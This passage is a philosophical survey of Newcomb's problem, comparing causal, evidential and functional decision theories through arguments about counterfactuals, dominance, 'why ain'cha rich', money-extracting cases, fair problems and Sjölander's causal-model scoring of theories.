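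The dispute is therefore over what "independent" means, and each side explains it with a different conditional. The counterfactual "B would still be empty if I took only B" may be true on the ordinary reading and false on FDT's. A follower of EDT uses a conditional probability instead of a counterfactual.

John Martin Fischer tried to avoid this dispute by arguing that a two-boxer can accept the relevant backtracking counterfactuals and still use the dominance argument. Carlson (1998) argued in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that this attempt fails. If Carlson is right, a two-boxer can't leave the question of backtracking open.

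Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, tried a different repair. They think Causal Dominance is false, and they replace it with a principle about "actual value", the value of the outcome that would result if the chooser took an option. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser doesn't know the actual value of either option, but she knows that two-boxing has the higher one by $1,000, and she will still know this after deciding to two-box. On their view, a chooser who can reliably be guided by actual value in this way should maximize it. But they define "would result" with a non-backtracking counterfactual. On the backtracking reading, a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 passed up an option whose actual value was probably $1 million. A one-boxer can therefore reject their argument for the same reason as before.

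### The friend who can see inside

Another argument for two-boxing adds a friend to the story. Suppose that the back of box B is glass and that a friend who wants the chooser to be as rich as possible is sitting behind it. If the friend sees a million dollars, she hopes the chooser will take both boxes. If she sees nothing, she hopes so even more, since otherwise the chooser will leave with nothing. The chooser can work this out without hearing a word. The friend knows everything that she knows and more, so it seems that she should do what the friend would advise. (The friend has to keep quiet, because the predictor could have taken spoken advice into account.)

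A follower of EDT agrees that her friend would advise taking both boxes. If she knew what was in B, her choice would no longer be evidence about it, and she would take both for the extra $1,000. But she rejects the step from "my friend would advise this" to "I should do it". Following the advice would get her $1,000 more whether B is full or empty, but it would also be strong evidence that B is empty, so she ignores it.

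A follower of FDT can reject the advice itself. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills B only if it expects the chooser to leave the $1,000 even when she sees the million. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. Someone who would do this doesn't think that seeing the contents settles what to take, so she has no reason to follow a friend's advice that is based on seeing them.

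To reject the argument, a follower of EDT has to say that she is right to take one box even though she knows she would take both if she looked inside, whatever she saw. A follower of FDT has to turn down $1,000 that she can see. Neither position is inconsistent, but an undecided person might find one of them hard to accept, and the argument would then give her a reason to two-box.

### An argument in the other direction

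Lewis, a two-boxer, explained the disagreement in 1981 by contrasting two kinds of conditional. The indicative "If Booth didn't shoot Lincoln, someone else did" is true, because we know that somebody shot him. The counterfactual "If Booth hadn't shot Lincoln, someone else would have" is probably false. Lewis wrote that indicatives convince one-boxers, who reason that if they take one box, they will be millionaires. Counterfactuals convince two-boxers, who reason that "if I took only one box I would be poorer by a thousand". This is a large concession from a committed two-boxer, because it implies that one-boxers haven't overlooked anything he could point out to them. Repeating the counterfactual is therefore unlikely to win them over.

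*Two-boxing is irrational* tries to turn Lewis's description into a reason to one-box. The argument depends on a principle about aims that we can state only by using a counterfactual. Such an aim can justify an act only by giving rise to another aim that we can state without one. Suppose a businessman wants to do better than his rival would have done in his place. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes his rival would have made $1 million. His aim gives rise to the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal but gives him no reason to prefer either of the other two.

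Suppose someone has decided to two-box and so believes that B is empty. Her aim is to get more than she would by taking only B. She believes she would get nothing that way, so her plain aim is to get more than nothing. But she can't deny that she *will* get more than nothing if she takes only B, since she still has evidence that people who do so find a million. Her plain aim therefore doesn't favour two-boxing. The one-boxer's plain aim is to get a million, and she doesn't expect two-boxing to achieve it.

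The two-boxer can escape this argument only by rejecting the principle about aims, and she has a good reason to reject it. The principle requires her to compare her options using indicative conditionals, even though she believes that the million isn't there and that taking only B would therefore get her nothing. She could say that her aim is to get more than she otherwise would. The businessman's case doesn't refute her, because what he will make if he takes a deal is the same as what he would make if he took it. So this argument depends on the choice of conditional as much as the dominance argument did.

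### Horgan's stalemate

In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981), Terence Horgan tried to argue directly for the one-boxer's conditional. He accepted Lewis's view that context settles how to read a counterfactual, and he argued that Newcomb's problem calls for the backtracking reading, which favours one-boxing. He reasoned that the chooser is confident that the prediction matches her choice, whatever she chooses, so for practical purposes the nearest world in which she chooses otherwise is one where the predictor foresaw that choice.

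A one-boxer can defend deciding by backtracking counterfactuals on the grounds that she would end up richer, since the predictor would have foreseen her choice and filled the box. But this defence is itself a backtracking counterfactual. A two-boxer can argue that, whatever is already in B, she would get $1,000 more by acting on the ordinary reading of counterfactuals, which assumes that reading. Horgan concluded in his 1985 paper that the dispute was a stalemate, because each side could defend its reading only with a further argument that relied on it.

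He also gave two arguments about what the chooser has the power to do when the predictor never errs. The two-boxer argues that if B is full, she has the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and if B is empty, she has the power to get $1,000 or nothing. Either way, she gets more by taking both boxes. The one-boxer argues that the chooser knows she will act as predicted, even though she doesn't know which choice she will make, so she doesn't have the power to make the prediction false. She still has the power to take one box or two, so she can get $1,000,000 or $1,000, and she should take only B.

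According to both arguments, she should take the best outcome in her power. The two-boxer works out what is in her power by holding the contents of B fixed, while the one-boxer holds fixed the match between prediction and choice. We can be confident that a reliable forecaster is right about tomorrow's weather before we have seen either the forecast or the weather, so a two-boxer might object, but would be wrong, that nobody can know a prediction will match a choice without knowing both. The two sides still disagree about whether a chooser may rely on such knowledge when she decides, which is their original disagreement in different words.

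In a later essay, Horgan dropped the appeal to counterfactuals and relied on this kind of knowledge alone. He still couldn't show that one-boxing was the only rational choice. He called Newcomb's problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", because maximizing expected utility and respecting dominance are both part of being rational, and here they conflict. On this view, the conflict exists within each reasonable person, not just between two camps that can't persuade each other.

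### Do all counterfactuals rest on a circle?

Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, thinks that Horgan's problem affects counterfactuals in general. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, he treats them as tools that people construct for a purpose, and he wonders why nobody constructs crazy ones, such as "if I published this post, the world would explode". The natural answer is that people who used crazy counterfactuals would make worse choices. But to give that answer, we have to imagine how people with different counterfactuals would fare in various possible worlds, and have some view about which worlds are possible.

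Suppose someone considers only two worlds possible, the actual one and one with unicorns and fountains of gold. We would say that she will choose badly, but we would be judging by the worlds *we* consider possible. By her own standard, people who plan for her two worlds choose best. Leong concludes that we can understand counterfactuals only from within a counterfactual perspective, and that we will tend to endorse whichever perspective we start from.

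In another post, *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, Leong argues that we may let the past vary in a counterfactual. If we change only the choice, we get someone who is the sort of person to go left until the moment she "magically" goes right. He finds it more natural to change her past as well, so that the imagined history obeys the laws of nature. But many people also have the intuition that the early universe would have been the same if they had chosen differently. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* discusses a 2023 theory that promises to respect both intuitions and finds it unconvincing. If we can't keep both, we have to give one up. Leong gives up the fixed past, while Lewis accepts a small violation of the laws. An appeal to what seems natural won't persuade someone who finds the other change more natural.

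Leong offered $1,000 for the best post on the circularity, and a user called tailcalled won. In *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* (2022), tailcalled argues that people invent counterfactuals but that causality is real. Many slightly different organisms have lived in a causal world, and those that reasoned causally left more descendants. This explains why people reason causally, and the explanation doesn't first assume any counterfactuals about which way of reasoning would be best.

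tailcalled also sketches a proof. Imagine that someone is choosing which of two AI programs to run, and that they differ only in that one follows CDT in more of its decisions. CDT selects the acts with the best expected consequences, so that program should do better. The proof assumes that the program affects the world only through its outputs, that it has unlimited computing power, and that the person choosing it cares only about consequences. tailcalled admits that none of this is realistic. If the program's code were publicly available, for example, others could read it and predict what it would do, and it could face problems like Newcomb's, where tailcalled thinks CDT fails.

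The first assumption therefore excludes the cases in dispute. A one-boxer can accept the proof, because she agrees that causal reasoning works when nothing else depends on how she decides. Martín Soto, commenting on tailcalled's post, objected that deciding which theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory. The evolutionary story avoids this objection if it only describes which organisms left descendants, but then it explains where a habit came from without showing that the habit is right when a predictor has modelled the chooser. tailcalled concedes that some of Leong's circularity may return.

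Leong thinks improvement is possible despite the circle. In his view all justification is eventually circular, but evidence can still change where people start from, as relativity changed what Kant had taken for granted about space and time. He admits that he has almost no idea how to reason within such a circle in general, and in *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* he adds that any method for doing so would also have to be judged from within a perspective. This is a problem for a justification that assumes nothing, but an argument meant to persuade someone needs only premises that she already accepts.

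### One rule or several reasons

For an ideal agent who judges every option by one rule, Soares is close to right. A follower of CDT who considers adopting FDT's counterfactuals asks what adopting them would cause. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction has already been made, so adopting them would only lose her $1,000. (She may be willing to bind herself before a prediction is made, but for causal reasons.) A follower of FDT considers what would happen if her procedure returned "switch to CDT". The predictor's model would return the same thing and box B would probably be empty, so she doesn't switch.

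Neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent breaks any rule of logic or probability. Fusco describes the two theories as different ways of supposing that one performs an act. Each produces a proper set of probabilities in which the act is certain, so requiring consistency doesn't favour either. An ideal agent's decision rule doesn't determine her beliefs, so she might even come to believe that the rival theory is the true account of rationality. She would still choose by her own rule unless switching scored better by that rule.

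A person usually comes to a theory because several principles seem right to her. She may think that people should not pass up free money, that they should listen to well-informed friends, and that they should prefer acts they would be glad to learn they had performed. An argument can move her by showing that two of these principles conflict, and she may then give up the one that led her to her theory. An ideal follower of CDT judges acts only by CDT, so an argument of this kind cannot move her.

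An argument begs the question, rather than merely failing to persuade, if it has a premise that only someone who already accepts its conclusion would grant. Soares's correspondent did this in the exchange published by MIRI, when discussing a case where Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for her there. The correspondent assumed that once she knows she will be in Damascus, going to Aleppo is the "best response". Soares replied that this is CDT's notion of a best response. By FDT's notion, she should stay if the journey costs anything, because Death would have foreseen the journey too. Horgan's two defences of the rival readings beg the question in the same way.

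The dominance argument doesn't have to persuade committed one-boxers. Someone who has never heard of Newcomb's problem may accept Causal Dominance after comparing the windshield, which her payment affects, with tomorrow's weather, which it doesn't. If she later learns that the principle requires two-boxing, she has a reason to two-box that she didn't get from the conclusion. A committed one-boxer will reject the principle, but that isn't a flaw in the argument when it is addressed to someone else.

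But the extortion example gives this person less support than it seems to. In everyday cases, her act usually gives her no evidence about things it doesn't affect. Paying an extortionist, for instance, doesn't change tomorrow's weather or give her evidence about it. So the example supports the evidential version of dominance just as well, and that version doesn't recommend two-boxing. To choose between the two versions, she needs cases where what her act affects differs from what it gives her evidence about.

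Spencer and Wells rejected Causal Dominance because of a case like this. A chooser presses a white or a black button and receives whatever is in the matching box. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expects her not to choose and nothing in the other. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand, but the predictor is correct 90% of the time about right-handed presses and only 50% of the time about left-handed ones. Wherever the money is, pressing a given button with her right hand gets her $5 more than pressing it with her left. Yet people who use their right hand average only $15 (10% of $100, plus $5), while people who use their left average $50. Spencer and Wells think she should use her left hand.

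Two philosophers who side with CDT on Newcomb's problem have abandoned its rule because they reject its recommendation to use the right hand in the button case. They still favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where they argue that a chooser can be confident that she will take both boxes and that doing so is best by CDT's standard. But in the button case, as soon as she is confident that she will press white with her right hand, she expects the money to be in the black box. A consistent follower of CDT would have kept the rule and used her right hand.

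Other arguments start from premises that don't mention predictors. Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, distinguishes using counterfactuals to control things from using them to reason about evidence. Someone who finds this distinction natural may decide that backtracking belongs only to the second use and become more confident in two-boxing. Viger, Hoefer and Viger argue for one-boxing from the premise that a rational person's states of mind fit together over time, much as a golf swing needs a follow-through after the ball has gone. They think this coherence links the choice to the prediction through a common cause. A follower of CDT already accepts the common cause and two-boxes anyway, but one who cares about being the same sort of chooser before and after the prediction might change her mind.

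Two people who start with the same mixture of intuitions may not reach the same theory. Leong thinks we can only start with the notions we have and make them consistent, and he suggests that this may lead from CDT to FDT. But he admits that people could resolve the inconsistencies in a different order, holding different assumptions fixed. For example, someone who starts with the friend behind the glass may become a two-boxer and accept that she will probably leave with only $1,000. Someone who starts with the exact twin may instead become a one-boxer and learn to ignore the friend.

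## Does it settle the dispute that one theory earns more?

Soares thought that something other than argument has to decide between the rival counterfactuals. Money is an obvious candidate, and he has used it himself. In *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, he writes that anyone who wants the million had better take only one box, and he discusses the two-boxers' answer under the heading "The Excuse". One-boxers often taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", from which Lewis took the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981).

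The taunt stands for an argument with four premises:

1. People who take one box leave with far more money, on average, than people who take both.
2. Everyone can foresee this before choosing.
3. The choosers want only money.
4. If people who take one option foreseeably end up with more of what they want, on average, than people who take another, it is irrational to take the other.

It follows that two-boxing is irrational. Two-boxers accept premises 1 to 3 and reject premise 4.

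Suppose that 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and that the predictor is correct about 99% of each group.

| Contents of B | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 990 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get $1,001,000 each |
| Nothing | 10 people get $0 each | 990 people get $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The one-boxers earned $979,000 more on average. But the two-boxers did $1,000 better among people whose box B was full, and also among those whose box B was empty. Given what was already in the boxes, every one-boxer gave up $1,000 by not taking both.

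Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. One group can do better than another in every subgroup but worse overall if its members mostly fall into the less fortunate subgroup. A hospital that takes the sickest patients may save more of the mild cases and more of the severe cases than its rival, yet have a lower overall survival rate. A patient should still prefer it, so overall averages can mislead. However, a follower of EDT would prefer that hospital too, because a patient who already knows how ill she is learns nothing more about her illness from her choice of hospital. In Newcomb's problem, though, the choice is evidence about which row of the table the chooser is in. The example therefore shows that premise 4 is too simple, but not which comparison matters in Newcomb's problem.

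### Unequal opportunities

Causalists usually reply that the two groups didn't have the same opportunities. Joyce argued in 1999 that a two-boxer makes the best of her situation, given the fixed contents of B, while a one-boxer does not. Schwarz develops this reply in a blog post also called *Why ain'cha rich?*. A one-boxer who got $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000, so leaving with a million was no great achievement. A two-boxer who got $1,000 chose the better of her two options, since she would have got nothing by taking only B.

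Schwarz compares the one-boxers' argument to telling someone to fly first class because people who fly first class are rich. He also imagines a dinner at which guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT. Earnings are relevant only if the people we compare faced the same choice.

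Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), agrees that two-boxing is best given what is in the box, but thinks this is irrelevant. In his view, causalists simply have an intuition that it matters how things would be if they acted otherwise, and they keep it despite overwhelming evidence that people who ignore this do better. Schwarz replies that evidentialists simply have an intuition that it matters how things *will* be if they act in a certain way, and that they give up a guaranteed $1,000 because of it.

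Ahmed and Schwarz disagree about when two people face the same choice. Ahmed thinks they do if they have the same information when they choose. Nobody in Newcomb's problem knows what is in box B, so on his view we should compare all the one-boxers with all the two-boxers, and the one-boxers earn more. Schwarz thinks they do only if everything relevant outside their control is also the same. On his view we should compare people whose boxes had the same contents, and the two-boxers earn more. Schwarz admits he can't justify his way of sorting people without begging the question, and he thinks Ahmed can't either. Ahmed's way of sorting amounts to judging a choice by its expected payoff given the act and the chooser's evidence, which is EDT's rule.

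A few writers have tried to show that one side is not entitled to its comparison. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues this against two-boxers, using a thought experiment about free will. In a Frankfurt case, someone makes a choice on her own, but a bystander would have forced her to make the same choice if she had been about to do anything else. Philosophers who use such cases typically claim that she had no opportunity to act differently. The paper argues that anyone who accepts this claim can't use the opportunity reply. But a two-boxer can reject the claim, as plenty of philosophers do.

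Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Chloe arrives at a new causal theory on which the sign of rationality is how much wealth someone *creates* in the long run, not how much she has. This gives two-boxers a connection between rationality and riches, but it won't persuade Erica. To separate the wealth a chooser creates from the wealth she would have had anyway, we have to ask what would have happened if she had chosen otherwise. Two-boxing creates $1,000 on the ordinary reading of that question, but probably destroys $999,000 on the backtracking reading.

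One can also accept earnings as a test and deny that EDT passes it. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that getting rich in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate EDT, because its followers' success doesn't generalize. To assess this argument, we need cases in which the theories' followers bet against someone and lose.

### Boxes that take money from followers of CDT

A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 has not lost anything, which makes the opportunity reply easier to accept. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which she would lose money she could have kept by walking away. They didn't ask for a theory that earns the most in every situation, which is impossible because someone can always set up a problem that rewards people just for following a rival theory.

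In one proposed case, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would *not* buy. Both believe the seller's predictions are 75% accurate. A buyer who takes a box therefore finds $3 in it only 25% of the time. She receives $0.75 on average for her $1, a loss of $0.25. Followers of EDT and of most other theories that recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem keep their money.

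A follower of CDT uses the probabilities she had before deciding, because her choice can't affect what is in the boxes. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted she would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains $3 unless the seller predicted that she would buy it, so the probability that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 the probability is p₀ + p₁. These sum to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂, which is at least 1 because p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1. At least one box must therefore have a probability of ½ or more of being full. By CDT's calculation, the expected profit from buying that box is at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so she buys it.

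If 1,000 such buyers accept the offer, about 750 lose $1 and 250 gain $2, so together they lose about $250. Each buyer also changes her mind as soon as she pays, because her purchase is evidence about the prediction and she now thinks her box is probably empty.

The seller can be much less accurate than this. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. Under CDT, buying one of the boxes has an expected profit of at least $0.05, but buyers get back only $0.945 of their $1 on average.

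Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, when the buyer knows all this, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer would lose nothing if she refused both this offer and the boxes. But she knows that she follows CDT and will therefore buy a box on Tuesday. She treats that future purchase like any other event and expects to lose $0.25 by it, so she pays the $0.20.

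A follower of CDT could perhaps make herself unpredictable, but Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that people can do this reliably. They mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. The buyer could toss a coin, but CDT never requires her to, since she will consider tossing it only if she is indifferent between the boxes. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so a follower of CDT would just pick a box.

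Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that the argument uses the wrong version of CDT. He prefers a version in which an option must have the highest expected utility at the time of choice, when the chooser takes into account what she is inclined to do. Buying either box then fails, because a buyer who is about to buy one thinks the other is the full one. Refusing fails too, because someone who is about to refuse thinks both boxes are full. Schwarz concludes that she should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

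If the seller *can* foresee it, this version of CDT doesn't recommend anything. Schwarz finds it intuitive that refusing is still better than buying, but he also takes seriously the view that rationality neither requires nor forbids any option here. He thinks paying $0.20 on Monday would then be reasonable for someone who expects to do something stupid on Tuesday. This version of CDT avoids recommending the loss, but it gives the buyer no advice even though the sensible choice looks obvious.

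The opportunity reply is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem. With the contents of B held fixed, two-boxing always earns more than one-boxing. But about three quarters of the seller's buyers find nothing, and with the contents of the boxes held fixed, each of them would have been $1 better off refusing. They can't complain that they never had the chance to break even, but they can reply that people who refuse also do badly by this standard. At least one box is always full, and when the seller correctly predicts a refusal, both are, so the person who refuses has passed up a profit of $2 on either box.

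A philosopher who finds the case decisive may still two-box. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the case "devastating" for orthodox CDT, but they describe a modified version of CDT that survives it. In this version, the buyer judges each option by whichever of several sets of probabilities is worst for it. Each box is likely to be empty under one of the sets, so she buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is still $1,000 better under every set. Their argument is therefore a reason to revise how CDT handles probabilities, and only indirectly a reason to one-box.

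### Bets that take money from followers of EDT

In *No Regrets* (2007), Arntzenius dismissed the taunt about riches by describing a case in which followers of EDT get poorer. The Yankees will play the Red Sox many times and win 90% of the games. Before each game, Mary must choose one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees pays $1 if they win and costs her $2 if they lose. A bet on the Red Sox pays $2 if they win and costs her $1 if they lose. Just before she chooses, a perfect predictor of both the games and her choices tells her whether she will win her bet.

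Suppose she follows EDT. If she hears that she will win, she expects to get $1 by betting on the Yankees and $2 by betting on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she expects the Yankees bet to cost her $2 and the Red Sox bet only $1. Either way, the Red Sox bet looks $1 better, so she makes it every time. A follower of CDT knows that neither the announcement nor her bet can change who wins the game. She values the Yankees bet at 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 and the Red Sox bet at −$0.70, so she bets on the Yankees.

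Over 1,000 games, they should do about this well:

| Announcement | Bets on the Yankees | Bets on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | 900 games, $1 gained in each | 100 games, $2 gained in each |
| "You will lose" | 100 games, $2 lost in each | 900 games, $1 lost in each |
| Average | $0.70 gained | $0.70 lost |

The two sides are reversed from the earlier table. Whichever announcement is made, the Red Sox bettor does $1 better, but on average does $1.40 worse. If earning less on average refutes two-boxing, it seems to refute EDT as well.

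Ahmed answers that the loss is not foreseeable in the relevant sense, because what matters is what the chooser can foresee from the evidence she has when she chooses. Once Mary hears that she will win, she can foresee that the Red Sox bet will pay more. This fits his view of Newcomb's problem, since in both cases he compares people with the same information. But, as Schwarz points out, we then evaluate each choice by EDT's own formula, so EDT could never lose. The original argument seemed to rest on the more neutral observation that one-boxers get rich.

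A follower of EDT also has less reason to complain of unequal opportunities here than a two-boxer had. Both bettors face the same games, with the same results, and could have made the same bets. Only the announcements differ, and they differ because of how each person is going to bet.

Ahmed and Price (2010), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, also object that the example is subtly incoherent in a way that undermines it as an argument against EDT. Whether or not they are right, the example depends on an odd assumption about the follower of CDT. In a footnote, Arntzenius stipulates that she doesn't know which theory she follows and has no opinion about which bet she will make. Suppose instead that she expects to bet on the Yankees and hears that she will lose. She can infer that the Red Sox will win, so by CDT's calculation she should now bet on them. If she then expects to bet on the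 Red Sox, she infers that the Yankees will win and wants to switch back. A self-aware follower of CDT therefore has no stable choice after bad news, much like the buyer of the seller's boxes, and she can't count on the $0.70 unless she ignores what she knows about herself.

Arntzenius's explanation of Mary's mistake creates a further difficulty for two-boxers. He considers someone who divides the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet" and finds the Red Sox bet better in both. He calls this a bad way to divide them, because winning or losing is correlated with which bet is made. He shows that someone with accurate probabilities who follows CDT will get the best average return if the possibilities are *not* correlated with the act. But the contents of B are correlated with the number of boxes people take, so a one-boxer could make the same complaint about dividing the possibilities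 into "B is full" and "B is empty". Arntzenius recognizes this, restricts his advice to normal circumstances and continues to two-box.

### Which problems are fair?

Arntzenius also considers Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where followers of CDT and EDT always find the large box empty. The people who get rich turn down money they can see, and he calls them insane. He thinks their wealth obviously doesn't make them rational.

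For Yudkowsky and Soares, the same example is evidence for FDT, because its followers end up rich. They know that no theory can earn the most in every problem, so they restrict their claim. In a passage quoted in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, they say FDT appears superior in problems where the chooser has no false beliefs and what she gets "depends only on the agent's behavior" in that problem, which they call "fair" problems. Schwarz's dinner is unfair because the guests' past opinions determine the menu, whatever they do at the table. MacAskill gives a harsher example, a world where followers of FDT are burned at the stake.

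Some restriction like this is reasonable, but MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares can't define the class of fair problems, as they admit in a footnote. He also thinks they beg the question when they claim that FDT gets more expected utility in the familiar problems, because they assume FDT's way of calculating it. How to calculate expected utility is what the theories disagree about, and followers of CDT hold that two-boxing has the higher expected utility.

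We can't apply the phrase "depends only on" without taking a side in the dispute. In Newcomb's problem, what the chooser gets depends on her act and on a prediction. If we hold the prediction fixed when we imagine her acting differently, the outcome doesn't depend only on her behaviour, and the problem is as unfair as the dinner. If we let the prediction vary with her behaviour, the problem is fair. The prediction could vary because her act is evidence about it or because it subjunctively depends on her procedure, so EDT and FDT can also disagree about which problems are fair. A two-boxer who accepts the restriction to fair problems therefore has no reason to accept that Newcomb's problem is fair.

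MacAskill also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares measure several different things. In some passages they ask how much utility followers of FDT get, in others how much people would get on average if they faced a problem repeatedly, and in others how well someone does across worlds other than her own. Which theory would serve someone best over her life depends on what her world is like. It probably wouldn't be CDT, EDT or FDT, because nobody could do the calculations for every decision, and simple rules of thumb would serve her better.

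Abram Demski, a researcher sympathetic to FDT, offered a more precise standard in the comments on MacAskill's essay. He prefers to discuss a related theory, updateless decision theory, under which someone uses the probabilities she had before observing anything to pick a rule for responding to whatever she might observe. A theory does best, by his standard, if its rules have the highest expected utility according to those earlier probabilities. Demski adds that a decision problem should come with a way of predictably putting people into it, and that we should judge people by how they deal with both the problem and the way they are put into it.

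By Demski's standard, Left is better in the bomb case, because a rule of taking Left leads to a fire about once in a trillion trillion times, while a rule of taking Right almost always costs $100.

MacAskill replied with an example about sandwiches. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. He argued that if she went by her earlier probabilities, she should still choose avocado. Demski had a good answer. The rule "choose whichever one you turn out to like" scores better by those probabilities than "choose avocado whatever happens", so she should choose hummus.

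His standard is clear but not neutral. He judges people before they observe anything, so he counts fires that almost never happen and ignores the fact that this chooser can see a bomb. Followers of CDT and EDT both think she should use what she sees.

### Scoring a theory by imposing it on everyone

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, thinks the dispute has lasted so long partly because philosophers say that a theory gets a case "right" without defining good performance. He uses tools from statistics to build models in which each variable's value is a function of the variables that cause it and an "error term", which stands for everything else that affects it. He represents a person as one complete set of error terms, and a population as a probability distribution over such sets.

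Two of the variables are the decision theory a person follows, *D*, and her beliefs about how the world works, *M*. If she follows EDT, she chooses the act *a* with the highest E(U | A = a), her estimate, based on *M*, of the average utility of people who do *a*. If she follows CDT, she chooses the act with the highest E(U(a)), her estimate of the average utility if an outside intervention made everyone do *a*. Sjölander adds his own theory, personal decision theory (PDT), under which a person maximizes her estimate of the utility she herself would get rather than the population's average.

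He then takes the position of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, perhaps by education or regulation. A theory's score is

E(U(d)),

the average utility that would result if everyone's *D* were set to the theory *d*.

Sjölander proves his main results by assuming that people have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to estimate, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. Under these assumptions, CDT scores at least as high as EDT, and PDT scores at least as high as any theory. Suppose 60% of people would be happier smoking and the other 40% not smoking. If everyone followed CDT, they would all smoke, because smoking is better on average, and 60% would be happy with the result, whereas everyone would be happy if they all followed PDT.

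PDT's victory is less impressive than it sounds, because its followers are better informed. A follower of PDT with correct beliefs knows exactly what would happen to her under every option, whereas followers of CDT and EDT know only averages for the population. Most philosophers would let a follower of CDT use whatever she knows about herself, and Sjölander suspects that some authors have always understood CDT this way.

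In Newcomb's problem, the assumption that a theory affects utility only through acts can fail, because a person's theory may also affect the prediction. The predictor might notice its effects on her eye movements, her body language or the activity of her brain. With *x* for the small prize and *z* for the large one, a theory's score becomes

E(U(d)) = x × P(people two-box under d) + z × (1 − P(the predictor expects two-boxing under d)).

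CDT and PDT lead people to two-box, while EDT leads them to one-box if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing when everyone follows CDT than when everyone follows EDT. CDT scores higher than EDT if and only if Δ < x/z.

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever theory the policy-maker imposes, Δ is 0.98, and EDT scores $990,000 to CDT's $11,000. If the predictor goes by nationality and half the population is Scottish, imposing a theory doesn't change any predictions, so Δ is 0 and CDT scores $501,000 to EDT's $500,000. EDT therefore scores higher unless the theory people follow has almost no effect on the prediction.

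Sjölander doesn't score FDT, but his reasoning covers any theory that leads everyone to the same act, provided that theories leading to the same act also lead to the same predictions. FDT recommends one-boxing when the predictor models the chooser's reasoning and two-boxing when the predictor goes by nationality, so it would tie for the highest score in both cases. This is because *D*, like the decision procedure that FDT intervenes on, influences both the act and the prediction. Sjölander notes that *D* resembles the variable in Levinstein and Soares's paper. But if the predictor goes only by eye movements that a theory happens to cause, one-boxing may score higher even though FDT may recommend two-boxing, since nothing has modelled the chooser's reasoning.

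Comparing theories by how much their followers earn is close to neutral when a policy-maker is deciding which theory to impose. Nobody is predicting her decision, so she should rank the theories the same way whether she follows CDT or EDT. But someone facing the two boxes in Newcomb's problem isn't imposing a theory on anyone. A follower of CDT can agree that it would be good if everyone followed EDT, and point out that the predictor has already made its prediction about her.

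Followers of EDT object for a different reason. Sjölander's score uses an intervention where they would use a conditional probability. Suppose the predictor bases its predictions on nationality, and 99% of Scots follow EDT while 99% of the English follow CDT. Followers of EDT then average $990,000 and followers of CDT $11,000, as in the first table above. But if we imposed a theory on people, those given CDT would earn $1,000 more than those given EDT. A chooser who follows EDT and doesn't know her own nationality cares about the difference between the people who one-box and the people who two-box, which Sjölander's score ignores.

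Sjölander doesn't expect everyone to accept his proposal, and he challenges critics to offer an equally precise alternative. His model makes the disagreement easier to see, because a two-boxer and a one-boxer can agree on every equation in it, including the score, and still disagree about whether the score should guide a single choice.

### Is there a neutral way to measure winning?

Clifton and DiGiovanni argue in *Winning isn't enough* (2024) that no definition of winning will settle the dispute. They were responding to a view they often met among colleagues in AI safety, that we can choose between decision theories by seeing which gets the most utility. They think any precise version of this view either counts a very wide range of decisions as rational or replaces the goals people have with some other goal.

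The least controversial version is that nobody should follow a plan when she is certain another available plan would leave her better off. The buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday breaks this rule. But many different ways of choosing satisfy it, so it rarely determines what someone should do. Clifton and DiGiovanni note that some philosophers would excuse even the buyer, because they regard the person who chooses on Monday and the person who chooses on Tuesday as separate decision-makers, each of whom only has to do well by her own judgment.

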